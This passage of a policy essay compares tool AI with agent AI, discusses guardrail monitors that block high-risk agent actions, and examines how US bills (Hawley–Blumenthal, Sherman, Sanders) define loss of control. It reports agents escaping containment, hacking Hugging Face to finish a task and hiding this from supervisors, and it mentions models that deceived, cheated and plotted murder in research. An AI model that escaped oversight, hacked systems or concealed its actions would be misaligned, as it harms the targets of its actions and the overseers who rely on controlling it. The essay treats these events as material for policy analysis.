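If capable machines are hard to control because they are autonomous, developers could try to build capable machines without autonomy. The charity evaluator Holden Karnofsky suggested something like this in 2012 and called it "tool AI". His example was Google Maps, which works out the best route and displays it but doesn't drive the car. A much more powerful tool could work out and display a plan for curing a disease, and leave people to decide whether to follow it.

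In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, suggests reading AGI as "autonomous general intelligence". He treats autonomy, generality and intelligence as three properties that can occur separately. He thinks systems that combine high levels of all three are the great danger, because they could replace people rather than assist them. He proposes that governments cap the computing power used for AI and impose the strictest legal liability for these systems.

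Aguirre includes autonomy in his definition of AGI because he wants to keep AI systems from having it. By "autonomous" he mainly means able to operate without human direction, so a system could qualify without being rebellious. A system that designs poisons only when ordered to would fall outside the combination that worries him most, which is autonomy, generality and intelligence together. It would still need rules against misuse, which his emphasis on autonomy doesn't provide.

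Bengio's Scientist AI, which would have no goals of its own, is a more technical version of the same idea. Developers would use it as a guardrail by having it estimate how likely an agent's next action is to cause serious harm, and blocking the action if the estimate is above some limit.

The guardrail's limit on the estimated chance of serious harm would have to be very low. If it blocked only actions with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance, an agent that took 1,000 actions a day, each just under the limit, would still cause serious harm about once every ten days. The estimates would also have to be right, even for situations that nobody has seen before.

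The main objection to all these proposals is that agents, systems that act for themselves, will outcompete systems that wait for a person, as the essayist Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). If a task has 200 steps and somebody needs two minutes to approve each, the approvals alone take six hours and forty minutes. A competitor whose system works without approvals avoids that delay. Branwen adds that acting makes a system more intelligent, because it can choose which data to gather and which calculations are worth doing.

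Turning a tool into an agent can also be easy. If a model can generate the next step in a task, a short program can carry out that step, return the result to the model and prompt it again. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill covers this case by including AI that "can easily be modified" to have the listed characteristics. But if nearly every capable model is easy to modify, almost none will count as capable AI without autonomy.

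This is the best practical defence of bundling capability with autonomy. Someone who says that AGI will be autonomous may be forecasting what companies will build rather than describing what intelligence is, and the forecast looks good. A regulator might reasonably treat every highly capable model as a future agent. Aguirre could reply that competition is why he wants legal limits rather than voluntary ones.

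The defence covers only operational autonomy, however. Companies gain nothing from agents that choose their own work, so market pressure makes goal autonomy or rebellion more likely only by accident.

### Laws that could count a good refusal as a failure

The AI that designs poisons would be less dangerous if it disobeyed. Its owner wants the weapon and nobody else is watching, so the last safeguard would be a refusal that the developer had built in. This applies Mirsky's argument for intelligent disobedience to a more dangerous case than a guide dog at a kerb. The job-sorting AI has the opposite fault and needs to obey one particular order more reliably.

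A law that only demanded obedience would therefore fix the job sorter but make the poison designer worse. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill comes close to this mistake. Its definition of loss of control includes a system that "behaves contrary to its instruction or programming by human designers or operators". A model that refuses an operator's request for a nerve agent fits this wording even if its designers wanted it to refuse, because disobeying either group is enough.

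The immediate harm would be small, because the bill would have officials count such incidents rather than punish them. But a model that refused dangerous requests could have a worse record in the government's data than one that refused none. Changing "or" to "and" would exclude designed refusals, though a model's "programming" would be hard to define when much of its behaviour comes from training. A simpler amendment would exempt refusals that leave people able to correct the system or switch it off.

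The Sanders and Casar summary is closer to the right distinction because it lists subverting shutdown commands and unauthorised cyberattacks as dangerous capabilities to remove, and neither includes declining a request.

A machine designed to override people to protect them can misjudge the situation, and a developer that decides what its models refuse has some power over everyone who depends on those models. Mirsky's guide robot can propose an alternative or ask for clarification before it overrides anyone. A law could require something similar, at least when there is time to ask.

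### Legislators who argue from a machine's will

Representative Brad Sherman's bill is the clearest example of a proposal focused on AI autonomy. The Office of Rep. Sherman's *The AI Research and Threat Assessment Act* explains that the bill addresses the possibility that AI will become "a 'creature' with its own objectives", rather than AI "as a tool in human hands". The bill would fund research and set up a programme at a federal standards agency to watch for and prevent self-awareness, ambition, self-preservation, self-replication and independent goal-setting in machines.

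Some of these are easier to monitor than others. Testers can look for a program that copies itself or dodges a shutdown, but they would need to define "ambition" before testing for it. Sherman's evidence doesn't quite fit his argument, because he cites research in which models deceived, cheated and plotted murder "in furtherance of a single goal", and somebody could have given them that goal. He also exaggerates when he claims that virtually nothing is being done about catastrophic risks, given the testing by METR, the UK AI Security Institute and the companies themselves.

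Sanders's argument has been more about human control of AI than about AI having a will of its own. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports an interview in which he asked whether people want a superintelligence that "could act independently of human control". The press release from the Office of Sen. Sanders contains the phrase "machines humans cannot control". Neither phrase implies that the machine wants to be free, although a listener could easily picture one that does.

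His announcement also referred to the break-in at Hugging Face. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment and hacked the company to find answers for a task they had been set. They tried to hide this, and acknowledged to one another that they were going against what their supervisors had asked. The agents disobeyed in order to complete an assignment, which counts against Gyges's description of such systems as doing roughly what people tell them.

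The evidence that events or experts influenced these bills varies in strength. Sherman's office says it developed his bill in consultation with Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. This documents Soares's influence on the bill, but doesn't show that the word "creature" came from him. Sanders named the Hugging Face incident himself. The evidence for the AI Kill Switch Act is mainly its timing. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports that its sponsors were due to introduce it days after OpenAI disclosed what it called an "unprecedented" cyber incident.

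The Sanders and Casar summary shares two distinctive phrases with the Hawley–Blumenthal bill of a year earlier, "match or exceed human cognitive performance" and "can easily be modified to exhibit". The later drafters probably copied them, or both bills drew on a common source. The later bill (as summarised) drops the autonomy condition from the definition and makes self-modification a precursor trait. A summary from the Office of Sen. Blackburn describes an evaluation programme that has the same name as Hawley and Blumenthal's and would also collect data on loss of control.

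The opposite argument, that machines are safe because they have no will, may have influenced policy, but this is so far conjecture. Andreessen's essay makes that argument, and he informally advised Trump's team after the 2024 election. But Roll Call attributes Trump's opposition to controls on AI to his dislike of a "globalist scheme" and his wish to stay ahead of China. In early December, according to Giella, Trump said that the technology "might be too super" and that "we have to be a little bit careful with that".
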